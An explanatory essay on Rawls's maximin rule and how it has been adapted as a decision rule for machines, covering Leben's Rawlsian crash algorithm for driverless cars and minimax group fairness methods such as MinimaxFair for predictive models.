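# Rawls's maximin rule as a decision rule inside machines

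## Rawls's theory and the rule taken from it

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when their outcomes are uncertain. The person deciding picks the option whose worst possible result is best. The rule belongs to decision theory, but many people know it through the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) used it to help explain why people choosing the principles of their society on fair terms would look first to whoever ends up worst off. Engineers and philosophers have since turned the idea into code for driverless cars, models that make predictions about people, and the training of language models. This code uses only a small part of Rawls's theory, and his reasons for that part depend on the rest.

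### The original position and the two principles

Rawls's theory starts from a thought experiment he called the original position, in which free and equal people must agree, once and for all, on the principles of the society they will live in. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, which means that none of them knows their own class, wealth, race, sex, talents, religion or plans in life, or whether they enjoy taking risks. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics. They also know that they will need what Rawls called primary goods, which help with almost any plan of life. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect.

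In this situation, even a chooser who cares only about their own plans has to consider every position in society, because any of them might turn out to be theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the choosers compare conceptions of justice from a list, two at a time, rather than bargaining or inventing principles of their own. Rawls gave most of his attention to the comparison with utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being. The agreement is hypothetical, and for Rawls a principle is right if people in the original position would agree to it.

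He argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote and the right to hold office, freedom of speech and conscience, protection from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. The second governs inequalities of income, wealth and authority, and has two parts. One part requires positions to be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same ability and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. The other part, the difference principle, requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

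Rawls ranks liberties above opportunity and opportunity above the difference principle, and a society may not give up something higher on the list to gain something lower. Even if people would happily surrender certain political rights for a large enough rise in income, his principles forbid the exchange wherever a society is able to secure those rights. The difference principle therefore applies only to choices among arrangements that already satisfy the other two principles. Someone who takes only "help the worst off" from Rawls leaves out the two principles he ranked above it.

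Rawls illustrated the difference principle with entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. Entrepreneurs may start life with better prospects only if lowering those prospects would leave the workers even worse off, perhaps because the incentive speeds up innovation and the workers share in the gains. Rawls did not try to settle whether economies really behave like this. In his example, as the entrepreneurs' prospects rise from a starting point of equality, the workers' prospects rise too until they reach a peak, after which every further gain for the entrepreneurs makes the workers worse off. The difference principle stops at the peak, whereas a utilitarian would continue past it as long as the entrepreneurs' total gains exceeded the workers' total losses.

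### Four rules on one table

Rawls explained maximin with a small table of money gains and losses. The three decisions in it all have different worst outcomes, so the table cannot show how leximin differs from maximin. To show the difference, the example below has three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who will live under one of three plans. Each number measures how well a person fares, on a scale that allows comparison between people.

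| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 24 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 17 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The utilitarian rule picks the plan with the highest total, which is also the plan with the highest average when the number of people is fixed. Here that is X, with a total of 24 and an average of 8. Maximin compares the plans only by the "Lowest" column, so it rules out X, where Ana gets 1, and leaves Y and Z tied.

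Leximin is maximin with a rule for breaking such ties. If the lowest scores are equal, it compares the second lowest, and so on upwards. The second-lowest score is 4 under Y and 6 under Z, so leximin picks Z, even though Y has the higher total. Maximin is hard to use without some tie-break of this kind, because it rates a plan that gives everyone 4 as just as good as a plan that gives one person 4 and the other two 9. Rawls stated a version of leximin for the difference principle, though he thought real societies would seldom need it, because large gains for the best-off can nearly always be made to help the worst-off too.

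Minimax is the same rule applied to losses or errors. It makes the largest one as small as possible. If 15 is a perfect score and a loss is the distance from 15, the largest loss is 14 under X and 11 under Y and Z, so minimax ties Y and Z, as maximin does. The match depends on measuring everyone's loss from the same point. If each person's loss is instead measured from the best that person could have had under any plan, Ana loses 3 under X and the others lose nothing. The largest loss is then 6 under Y and 7 under Z, so minimax picks X. The same subtraction, applied to possible circumstances instead of people, gives the rule decision theorists call minimax regret, which *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists beside maximin among the standard rules for choosing without probabilities. Anyone who writes a minimax rule into a program therefore has to decide what counts as a loss, and that decision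 can matter more than the choice of rule.

### When maximin is a sensible rule

Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday use. He wrote that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" and gave a counterexample. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, maximin selects the second option because its worst payoff is 0.001 rather than 0, even though the first could pay 1,000 and the second at most 1. Rawls agreed that this choice is irrational when n is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that taking the guaranteed 1/n is perfectly reasonable if the chooser needs it to stay alive.

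The circumstances have to justify maximin's caution, and Rawls named three conditions that together do so. First, the chooser has no sound basis for estimating how likely the outcomes are. Second, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees. Third, the other options include outcomes that a person could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position meets all three conditions for using maximin to a high degree. The veil of ignorance leaves people no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in a given social position. The two principles guarantee equal liberties and a decent standard of living, so there is little reason to gamble for more. A utilitarian society might restrict some people's liberties if that raised total welfare. The choice is also final and binds the choosers' descendants. A person with serious religious convictions would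 not stake the freedom to practise them on an unknown chance of a larger income, and behind the veil everyone has to allow that they may be such a person. Rawls later gave the missing probabilities only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two conditions. On that view, even someone who knew the odds would have reason to refuse the gamble.

Readers have often thought that Rawls simply assumed the caution behind the maximin rule. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, points out that Rawls rejected that reading and said a mere stipulation "would indeed have been no argument at all". The caution is supposed to follow from the situation in which the choice is made. A designer who borrows the rule for a machine likewise needs to explain why the machine's situation calls for caution.

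### Why the difference principle is something else

Maximin and the difference principle both focus on the lowest number in a row, which makes them easy to confuse, but their columns mean different things. When one person chooses under uncertainty, the columns are circumstances that might arise, and only one of them will. When institutions distribute goods, the columns are people (in Rawls's version, typical members of each social position), and each has to live with their number. Playing safe with one's own future is a matter of prudence, but it takes a further argument to show that Ben and Chloe owe Ana the difference between X and Z.

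Rawls insisted on the separation. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, described the standard for distribution and the rule for uncertain choices as "two very different things" and promised reasons for the first that owed nothing to the second. In *A Theory of Justice* he declined to call the difference principle "maximin" at all, partly so that nobody would think it rested on an extreme fear of risk. (The title of the 1974 article did not help.)

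According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls used the maximin argument mainly to defend the equal liberties and fair opportunity. Maximin is no longer a rational rule, even in the original position, when the rival principle guarantees those things and a social minimum before maximising the average, because the worst outcome is then bearable. The difference principle therefore needs its own support, which many who borrow the maximin rule miss. Rawls offered several kinds, including two arguments that do not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The first starts from equal shares. The choosers have no reason to accept less than an equal share and no grounds to expect more, so they allow departures from equality only when everyone gains, which in effect gives a veto to those who gain least. The second is about whether people could keep the agreement in good faith. It is hard to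 keep willingly supporting a society that requires those with the least to accept still less so that others can have more.

### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known attack came from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that people behind the veil would maximise average well-being. He reasoned that if I might turn out to be any of n people and know nothing more, I should assign a probability of 1/n to being each of them. My expected well-being is then (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the average well-being of the society I am choosing. For the three plans above, the averages are 8 for X, about 5.7 for Y and about 5.3 for Z, so on this reasoning a rational chooser takes X. Rawls replied that nothing the choosers know supports equal probabilities. In his view, they come from a convention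 for filling in missing probabilities, and adopting it here brings in the utilitarian answer indirectly. He also doubted that the resulting number means anything. A person ordinarily weighs possible futures by one set of aims, but this average adds up lives that different people value by different and conflicting aims, as if the chooser had no aims to protect.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different moral ideals in their exchange about probability. On this reading, Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. That seems right, and it means that a programmer cannot calculate which rule the veil of ignorance supports. The two positions may still differ less in practice than in philosophy. Rawls allowed that people who compute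 averages, but who dread the worst positions as strongly as the stakes warrant, would weight those positions so heavily that their choices would come close to the difference principle.

### From the theory to machines

Rawls wrote his principles for a society's main institutions, but work on three kinds of machine has also drawn on these ideas. In a crash algorithm for a driverless car, the columns of the table are the people a collision puts at risk, and the numbers could be their chances of survival. A maximin car chooses the manoeuvre that gives the person in most danger the best chance. With predictive models, the columns are groups of people, and the number is the group error, which is the model's average error on members of that group. Because errors are losses, the rule becomes minimax, and training aims to minimise the largest group error. Developers often train language models with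 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. A maximin version groups people by their preferences and trains the language model for the group it satisfies least.

All of these uses run into a problem that Rawls came to think his first book had handled badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* recounts that by the time he wrote *Political Liberalism* (1993), he had found an inconsistency in his account of how a just society keeps its members' support. Central to the later book is what he called reasonable pluralism, the idea that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about morality and religion because evidence is hard to weigh and lives differ. He therefore looked for an overlapping consensus,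 in which people support the same political principles for different moral reasons, a Catholic for Catholic reasons and an atheist for others. A car or language model that uses maximin also acts on people who reject the rule, including those who think plan X is clearly the best. Critics call this value imposition, meaning that it subjects people to a contested moral view without a justification they could accept. Whether they are right is the broadest dispute over these machines.

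## The case for protecting the worst-off person in a crash

Derek Leben, a philosopher then at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, set out a maximin procedure for driverless cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He offered it as an alternative to the utilitarian rule for situations where every manoeuvre open to the car will harm either pedestrians or passengers. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he defended the procedure at length, changed how it handles ties and applied it to other machines.

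Engineers often answer that a well-built car will hardly ever face such a choice. Leben agrees that the choice will be rare, but American drivers covered about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so cars ten times as safe would still have about 3,000 a year. A car that tries to avoid all collisions also has to rank them. If its software treats every obstacle as equally bad to hit, then hitting a person counts as no worse than hitting a bollard. Most of the time the ranking only moves the car slightly nearer to the wall or to the cyclist as it slows down, but over billions of journeys those small movements affect who is harmed.

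### Morality as a solution to a problem of cooperation

Rawls began with the original position. Leben starts further back, with what morality is for. He argues that moral judgements evolved, biologically or culturally, because they get self-interested creatures to cooperate, and that moral theories are attempts to make those judgements consistent. One can therefore test a theory much as one would test a bridge design, by whether it does its job. (Leben concludes that moral questions have objective answers, a view that bears on the later dispute about value imposition.)

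His main example of the job is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game. Two farmers, Sean and Ethan, can each help with the other's harvest or refuse. If both help, each gets 2, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Sean does better by refusing whatever Ethan does, because he gets 3 instead of 2 if Ethan helps and 1 instead of 0 if Ethan refuses. The same is true for Ethan. Two farmers who follow their own interests therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. Leben calls a situation a cooperation problem if self-interest leads people to one outcome when they would all have preferred another that was available.

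Simple strategies can work when the same players meet repeatedly. In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for computer programs. The winner, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Leben thinks ordinary morality has a similar structure, since it forbids harming people who have harmed nobody and permits some retaliation against those who have. But Tit-for-Tat gives no guidance when helping one innocent person means harming another, which is the choice the car faces. Leben wants a principle that covers both kinds of case, and he tests candidates by whether they pick the cooperative outcome in cooperation problems.

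The utilitarian rule selects mutual help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which gives the highest total payoff. Leben then changes one payoff so that Sean gains 1,000 by exploiting Ethan.

| Outcome | Ethan | Sean | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only Ethan helps | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Only Sean helps | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither helps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

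A utilitarian would now have Ethan submit to exploitation, while maximin still selects mutual help. A libertarian rule, which forbids violating rights but never requires anyone to help, works in both versions of this game but fails in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting a hare takes nothing from the other hunter and so violates no right. Under the libertarian rule, both may therefore end up with hares when each would rather have shared a stag, whereas maximin selects hunting the stag together.

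Leben claims that maximin, with leximin's tie-break, produces cooperation in every such game, but the claim is too strong as it stands. Suppose Sean gets 1 and Ethan gets 10 if neither helps, and they get 2 and 11 if both do. If only Ethan helps, they get 5 each. If only Sean helps, he gets 0 and Ethan gets 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. But maximin picks the outcome where only Ethan helps, which leaves him with 5 instead of the 10 he would get if neither helped.

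The claim becomes true if one measures payoffs as gains or losses relative to what each player would get without cooperation. When some outcome makes everyone better off, its smallest gain is above zero. Maximin picks an outcome whose smallest gain is at least as large, so that outcome must make everyone better off too. Maximizing the total doesn't guarantee this, because one player's large gain can outweigh another's loss. This change fits Leben's argument elsewhere in the book for measuring payoffs as changes from where people start.

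This is a good argument for using maximin to share the benefits of cooperation, but it supports the crash algorithm less strongly. Other rules pass the same test, such as picking the highest total among the outcomes that make everyone better off. And when a car has to hit somebody, no outcome makes everyone better off. Leben needs the veil of ignorance to extend the argument from the farmers to the car.

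### Hiding the number of people

Leben treats the veil as a tool for producing cooperation. People fail to cooperate because their interests diverge, so hiding whatever distinguishes them gives them all the same interest. He disagrees with Harsanyi about how much the veil should hide. Leben accepts that Harsanyi's reasoning works for a chooser who knows how many people are in each position. In his example, one plan gives each of six people 10, and another gives one of them 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 20 from the unequal plan, twice as much as from the equal one.

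Leben answers by hiding the numbers as well. If all I know is that somebody will get nothing, and it could be five people or five million, I have no odds to work with, so the safe choice is the plan with the better minimum. He calls this a thick veil and thinks Rawls had it in mind too. He also defends it by its results, arguing that it leads to a rule that secures cooperation, while the rule from the thin veil sometimes fails to.

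A utilitarian will reply that the number of people in danger is the most important fact about a crash, and that using a veil thick enough to hide it decides the question in advance. Leben can say that counting people is how a majority's interests come to override one person's. But his case depends heavily on the cooperation argument, because without it, choosing between a thick and a thin veil looks very much like choosing between maximin and the utilitarian rule.

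### How the algorithm chooses

The algorithm needs three kinds of information. The players are all the people whom the car's choice could affect, inside it or outside. The actions are the manoeuvres still open to the car. The payoffs are estimates, between 0 and 1, of each player's chance of surviving each action, which engineers could base on records of past accidents. Survival stands in for health, which Leben counts among the primary goods along with life, opportunity and essential resources. The car then works through four steps:

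1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action.
2. Compare these lowest chances and pick the action with the highest.
3. If two or more actions tie, mask the tied values (leave them out) and repeat the first two steps with the values that remain.
4. If no values remain and the actions are still tied, choose between them at random.

John Danaher, who writes about law and the ethics of technology, gives an example in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2017 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. A car is carrying one passenger when four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked vehicle. The car can either brake, in which case it will still hit them, or swerve into a wall. Anyone the collision spares has a 0.99 chance of survival.

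| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so a maximin car brakes and hits the pedestrians. Expected deaths, the sum of everyone's chances of dying, are 3.81 for braking (4 × 0.95 for the pedestrians plus 0.01 for the passenger) and 1.03 for swerving (0.99 for the passenger plus 4 × 0.01 for the pedestrians). A utilitarian car would therefore swerve. A maximin car would brake even if there were forty pedestrians, because it compares only the lowest chance of survival under each action and ignores how many people share it.

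Exchanging the two low survival chances gives a pedestrian who is hit a 0.01 chance and a passenger who hits the wall a 0.05 chance. The lowest chance is now 0.01 for braking and 0.05 for swerving, so the maximin car swerves. Expected deaths barely change, to 3.97 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, and the utilitarian car swerves in both versions. The maximin car's choice between putting one person or four at high risk of death therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points in the estimates.

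If both low numbers are 0.05, the result depends on how the car masks ties, which Leben changed. In his earlier version, the car masks every copy of the tied value, which removes all four pedestrians' chances under braking and the passenger's chance under swerving. The remaining values are all 0.99, so the actions tie again and the car chooses at random. In the book, the car uses leximin, which masks one copy at a time. After the first round, three pedestrians are still at 0.05 under braking, while everyone left under swerving is at 0.99, so the car swerves and spares the four pedestrians.

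Leben changed his mind because the old method could miss an obvious improvement. For example, three people might get either 1, 2 and 2 or 1, 1 and 2. The first option is better for one person and worse for nobody, but the old method masks every 1, leaving only 2s on both sides, and so treats the options as equally good. Leximin masks only one 1 from each option, compares the lowest remaining values, 2 and 1, and picks the first option. Leben also draws on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's idea that a person whose loss makes no difference because someone else is suffering the same loss has reason to complain that the rule ignores them.

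The change makes the algorithm easier to defend, since few people would accept a car that chose at random between one death and four. It also lets a tiny difference in probability decide who is hit. If the pedestrians would have a 0.05 chance of surviving a collision, the car swerves to spare them when the passenger's chance of surviving the swerve is 0.05, but drives into them when it is 0.049. An obvious objection is that such a small disadvantage to one person should not outweigh four lives. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2018) criticizes the 2017 version of the algorithm.

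### Steering by the worst risk

A real car has hundreds of possible paths and has to keep revising its choice among them. Leben proposes that it estimate each person's risk of harm on each path from the speed and angle of the impact, the person's age and size, and how much protection they have. The estimate leaves out race, religion and occupation. Suppose one path gives the car's occupant a risk of 10 and a cyclist a risk of 80. A utilitarian car scores the path at 90, the sum, while a maximin car scores it at 80, the worst individual risk. A car that counts only its occupant's risk scores it at 10. Two Mercedes-Benz representatives said in 2016 that their company's cars would put the occupants first.

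Leben borrows a method from robot navigation to turn the scores into steering. The road is treated like a rubber sheet that dips at the destination and rises around each obstacle, and the car rolls downhill. The height of each rise is the risk of death for whoever would fare worst in that collision. The car therefore keeps further away from a cyclist than from a well-protected van, even when no crash is imminent. A strong enough pull from the destination could in theory drag the car over one of the rises, though an engineer would presumably limit the pull to prevent this. Leben accepts this possibility as a consequence of his view that acting morally is almost always, but not always, in an agent's interest.

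Leben predicts that utilitarian cars would have fewer collisions overall but that maximin cars might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this by simulating millions of encounters. The prediction about fatal collisions is far from obvious, because in Danaher's example maximin picks the manoeuvre with nearly four times as many expected deaths. Any advantage would have to come from ordinary driving, where keeping well clear of the most vulnerable people may prevent the worst crashes.

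### Life-years, helmets and hard verdicts

Some people would object that survival isn't all that matters, because a child who dies loses more life than a pensioner does. According to Danaher, Leben replied that a designer could account for this with quality-adjusted life years, a health care measure of the years a person has left, adjusted for health. The car would need everyone's score before it chose, perhaps from devices that people had to carry, and Danaher points to the social harm of such surveillance. In the book Leben still thinks the original position could justify the weighting, but he is wary of it, partly because it comes close to ranking people by their value to society.

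The weighting can also produce the opposite of what the objector wanted. Suppose a car must hit either a younger person with 30 such years left or an older one with 5, and that being hit cuts the chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.05. If the payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the years left, hitting the younger person leaves them with 1.5 expected years and the older person with 4.95. Hitting the older person leaves that person with 0.25. Under maximin the car hits the younger person, because the lowest payoff is then 1.5 rather than 0.25. If the payoff is instead the change in expected years, the younger person would lose 28.2 if hit and the older one 4.7, so the car hits the older person. A designer who wants to favour the young therefore has to count losses, as Leben does in the book.

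Another objection is that the algorithm rewards people for being more likely to die. In Danaher's example, the passenger is safe only because the wall is slightly deadlier than the car's bumper. In *Slate* in 2016, Jesse Kirkpatrick described a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists. It will hit the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Riders might then leave their helmets at home. A utilitarian car would make the same choice, so the problem is not unique to maximin.

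Leben answers the worry about incentives convincingly. Crashes in which a car must choose its victim are extremely rare compared with ordinary crashes, in which a helmet protects its wearer. Going without a helmet to avoid being chosen would be like refusing to wear a seat belt because seat belts occasionally cause injuries. He is less convincing on fairness. He says that words like "target" and "punish" imply an intention to harm, whereas the algorithm only selects the option with the best minimum. He also says that if people in the original position would choose leximin, its verdicts are fair by definition. But the rider with the helmet still bears a risk because they were careful, whatever anyone intended, and the argument from definition will persuade only those who already accept that people behind the veil would choose leximin.

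Many people find it hard to accept that, under maximin, the car drives into four people to spare one. As Danaher reports, Leben replies that people who truly did not know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian might come to favour maximin, and that any moral rule, followed consistently, leads to some results that seem wrong. The book adds that if moral intuitions are rough habits that evolved to support cooperation, they may be unreliable in situations as unusual as this one. These replies show that a shocking result is not enough to refute the rule. But utilitarians can say the same about their own shocking results, so the replies don't favour maximin over utilitarianism, its main rival.

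### Rescue, medicine and weapons

Leben intends the rule for any machine whose decisions could harm people. In a rescue, he measures what each person would lose by being left until later, compared with their condition beforehand. If the sick would lose 80 points of survival by waiting and the healthy would lose 50, the robot helps the sick first. If two people would lose the same amount, it chooses between them at random. If everyone in two groups would lose the same amount, it saves the larger group.

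The order reverses in a catastrophe that almost nobody left behind will survive. Someone already close to death might lose 30 points, while a healthy person would lose 99, so the robot saves the healthy person first. Leben accepts that it should do so no matter how many sick people die as a result. He compares this with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans stopped giving the sickest patients priority for evacuation. The "worst-off" person here is the one with the most to lose, who may have been the best-off person in the building before the disaster. This differs greatly from Rawls's least advantaged, whom he identified by their position in society rather than by how much they had lost.

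Medicine usually leaves time to ask people what they want, and Leben lets their answers replace the machine's default values. Without that step, he points out, a robot shop assistant would refuse to sell cigarettes because they slightly lower the customer's chance of survival. The step has harder consequences in hospital cases like that of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who had gangrene in both feet and refused amputation. Her doctors judged her incompetent to decide. Leben would have a robot respect any clear refusal and act on its own judgement only when a patient cannot respond, because he doubts that a machine could reliably tell when a patient is incompetent.

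For police robots, Leben compares three responses to a violent attack. The victim loses 70 points if the robot does nothing, while the attacker loses 10 if restrained and 99 if killed. The robot counts the attacker's losses as much as anyone's and picks the response with the smallest worst loss, so it restrains the attacker. By the same reasoning, a military robot would capture enemy soldiers instead of killing them wherever it can, and keep civilian casualties as low as possible. But Leben suspects that fully autonomous weapons are too dangerous to build, since the rule is useless once somebody has hacked the machine or switched the rule off. He sees more promise in weapons that humans help to control, with leximin shaping what the machine recommends and what it refuses to do.

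## The case for minimising the worst group's error in predictive models

Leben's car works out what each manoeuvre would do to the people around it. Developers train a model that predicts who will repay a loan, or which patients will die, on thousands of past cases, and by the end of training they have largely fixed how often it will be wrong about each kind of person. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off therefore compares groups instead of individuals, though how to draw the groups is disputed. Computer scientists call a model minimax fair if its highest group error is no higher than that of any other available model, and they call this standard minimax group fairness.

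### How a good average hides a small group

Developers normally train a model to minimise its average error over all the training examples. If group k supplies a share pₖ of the examples and has error gₖ, the average is p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If a group supplies 2% of the examples, halving its error from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the average by 0.004, the same as a fall of about 0.0041 in everyone else's error. When one model cannot suit both the small group and the majority, training will usually favour the majority.

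Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, reduced the problem to a model that has to give everyone the same number. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the error is the distance from the right answer. If 90% of people belong to the first group, answering −1 gives the lowest average error, 0.2, with no error for the majority and an error of 2 for the minority. The minimax answer is 0, which gives both groups an error of 1, halving the largest error but raising the average to 1.

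The gap can also grow over time. People whom a speech recogniser often misunderstands tend to stop using it, so the developers have fewer recordings of their accent when they train the next version. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 users who began with similar accuracy. Once one group became slightly smaller by chance, retraining to minimise average error favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the smaller one. The paper treats accuracy as a resource to share out, and cites Rawls's claim that the difference principle is stable because the worst-off have reason to keep supporting the arrangement. The analogy is loose, since leaving an app matters much less than rejecting a constitution, but the risk of losing users gives a company its own reason to look after the people it serves worst.

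### Equal errors and levelling down

Requiring equal errors across groups, a popular remedy, can cause what philosophers call levelling down, where one group is made worse off and no group benefits. The hope is that the higher error will fall to match the lower, but often it can't, because the available data are less informative about one group or because its members' outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose that no available model gets group A's error below 0.30, and that one model achieves 0.30 for A and 0.10 for group B. The equality requirement excludes that model but allows one with an error of 0.30 for both groups, which makes three times as many mistakes about B's members and no fewer about A's.

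*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where most of the families concerned may be disadvantaged. Making the predictions worse for some of these families without benefiting the rest cannot be justified as redistribution from rich to poor. Rawls's leximin version of the difference principle also rules this out, because it lets the better-off keep an advantage that does not harm the worst-off.

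Every group does at least as well under a minimax model as under any equal-error model that was also available. Suppose the equal-error model gives every group the error g. A minimax model's largest group error is the lowest that any available model achieves, so none of its group errors can exceed g.

The argument is sound, but it applies only when comparing models of the same class, by the same measure of error, on the same data. It does not show that every group does better than under ordinary training, which often suits the larger groups best. Minimax alone also does not rule out the model with errors of 0.30 and 0.30, because its largest error is no worse than its rival's. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) solve this problem by choosing only among models that nobody could improve for one group without making them worse for another. They call this avoiding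 unnecessary harm. They also show that policymakers who still insist on equal errors can do no better than to take the minimax model and worsen its predictions for the better-served groups until all the errors match.

Someone who favours equality can reply that this argument takes the data as given. If group A's error is 0.30 because nobody collected enough examples from it, the best response is to collect more, and a developer who has already reached the minimax may feel no pressure to do so. Collecting more data is compatible with minimising the worst group's error. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the weight a planner gives a group's errors from the amount of data on that group, so a developer can oversample a group without counting its errors more heavily.

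Maximin and equality can also lead to the same allocation when a model distributes a scarce resource. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the maximin allocation gives every group the same share of members who both need the resource and get it. If one group had a larger share, moving some of the resource to the worst-off group would raise the minimum. Equality here doesn't require levelling down, in which a loss helps nobody, because one group can use what another gives up.

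### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues find the minimax model with an algorithm called MinimaxFair, which treats training as a game between two procedures, a learner and a regulator. Each group has a weight, which starts at its share of the data, so the first model is the ordinary one. Every round has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …, where λₖ is the current weight of group k.
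2. The regulator multiplies each λₖ by exp(ηgₖ), where the step size η controls how fast the weights move. Groups with high errors gain weight relative to the rest.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and errors of 0.10 and 0.40, and the step size is 1. The update gives 0.8 × exp(0.10) ≈ 0.884 and 0.2 × exp(0.40) ≈ 0.298. Dividing each by their sum, 1.182, gives new weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Before the update, a small cut in the second group's error counted a quarter as much as the same cut in the first group's. Now it counts about a third as much, so the next model will tend to have a slightly lower error on the second group.

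After the last round, the algorithm keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. This can give the worst group a lower average error than any single model would. If one model has group errors of 0.40 and 0.20 and another has 0.20 and 0.40, choosing between them with equal probability gives each group an average error of 0.30. But two applicants with identical records may get different answers, which a bank would have trouble explaining to the one it refused.

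Diana and colleagues prove that the largest group error comes within ε of the best possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. With ε = 0.05, four groups need about 277 rounds and eight need about 416. Cutting ε to 0.01 with four groups raises the number to about 6,900. Every round trains a whole model, so greater precision adds far more computation than extra groups do. The proof uses a known result about repeated games. Over many rounds, the regulator's updates do almost as well as the best fixed weights in hindsight, and a learner that always responds to such an opponent with its best model ends up close to the minimax.

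The proof also assumes an oracle, meaning a procedure that always finds the model with the lowest weighted error. Linear regression has one because its squared error is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm can find the lowest point directly. Models that give yes-or-no answers generally don't, because the number of wrong answers changes in jumps as the model changes. Developers therefore train these models on a smooth substitute such as log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The guarantee then applies to log-loss but not to the number of mistakes, so Diana and colleagues describe the algorithm in these cases as a principled heuristic. This is a serious limit, since decisions about loans, bail and jobs are mostly yes-or-no. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses the problem of minimising the worst group's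 error, with synthetic data, to time new solvers. All but one of the existing methods it tried failed because they produced numbers too large for the computer.

Algorithms for equal errors may also have to give a group a negative weight, which MinimaxFair never does, to raise that group's low error to the level of the others. A negative weight rewards the learner for getting the group's members wrong, and it destroys the bowl shape that makes linear regression easy to solve.

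A second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, lets the designer set a ceiling γ and minimises the average error among models whose group errors all stay at or below it. The regulator adds weight to a group whose error is above γ and removes added weight from a group below it. Setting γ to its lowest feasible value gives the minimax model with the lowest average error. Raising γ lowers the average error but weakens the protection for the worst group. The convergence guarantee is much weaker than the first algorithm's. For four groups and ε = 0.05 the bound is about 16.6 million rounds, so it proves that the method converges but doesn't indicate how long to train.

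### What the experiments found

The COMPAS data set holds arrest records from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Diana and colleagues used 4,904 of these records and protected groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. The minimax model's largest group error was about 0.325, with others as low as 0.295. An established equal-error algorithm gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, so its predictions were worse for every group than the minimax model's. Both results are training errors from one simple kind of classifier, so the gap could be smaller for other models.

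Levelling down was milder on 8,760 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Seoul, grouped by season. Moving from minimax to equal errors left the errors for spring and summer unchanged and raised those for autumn and winter to match. When predicting violent crime in 1,594 American communities, the ordinary model had its largest error in places where Black residents were the largest group. MinimaxFair reduced the largest squared error for any group to just under 0.02. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, and communities where white residents were the largest group had a slightly lower error. Minimax models often produce nearly equal errors because training lowers the worst group's error until any further cut would push another group's error above it.

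The protection carried over to new cases when the groups were large. When a quarter of the bicycle data was held back for testing, the group errors were nearly identical in training and testing. On 50,790 records of internet connections, the largest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 in testing. But the theoretical guarantee for new cases weakens as the smallest group shrinks, and people in small groups most need the protection.

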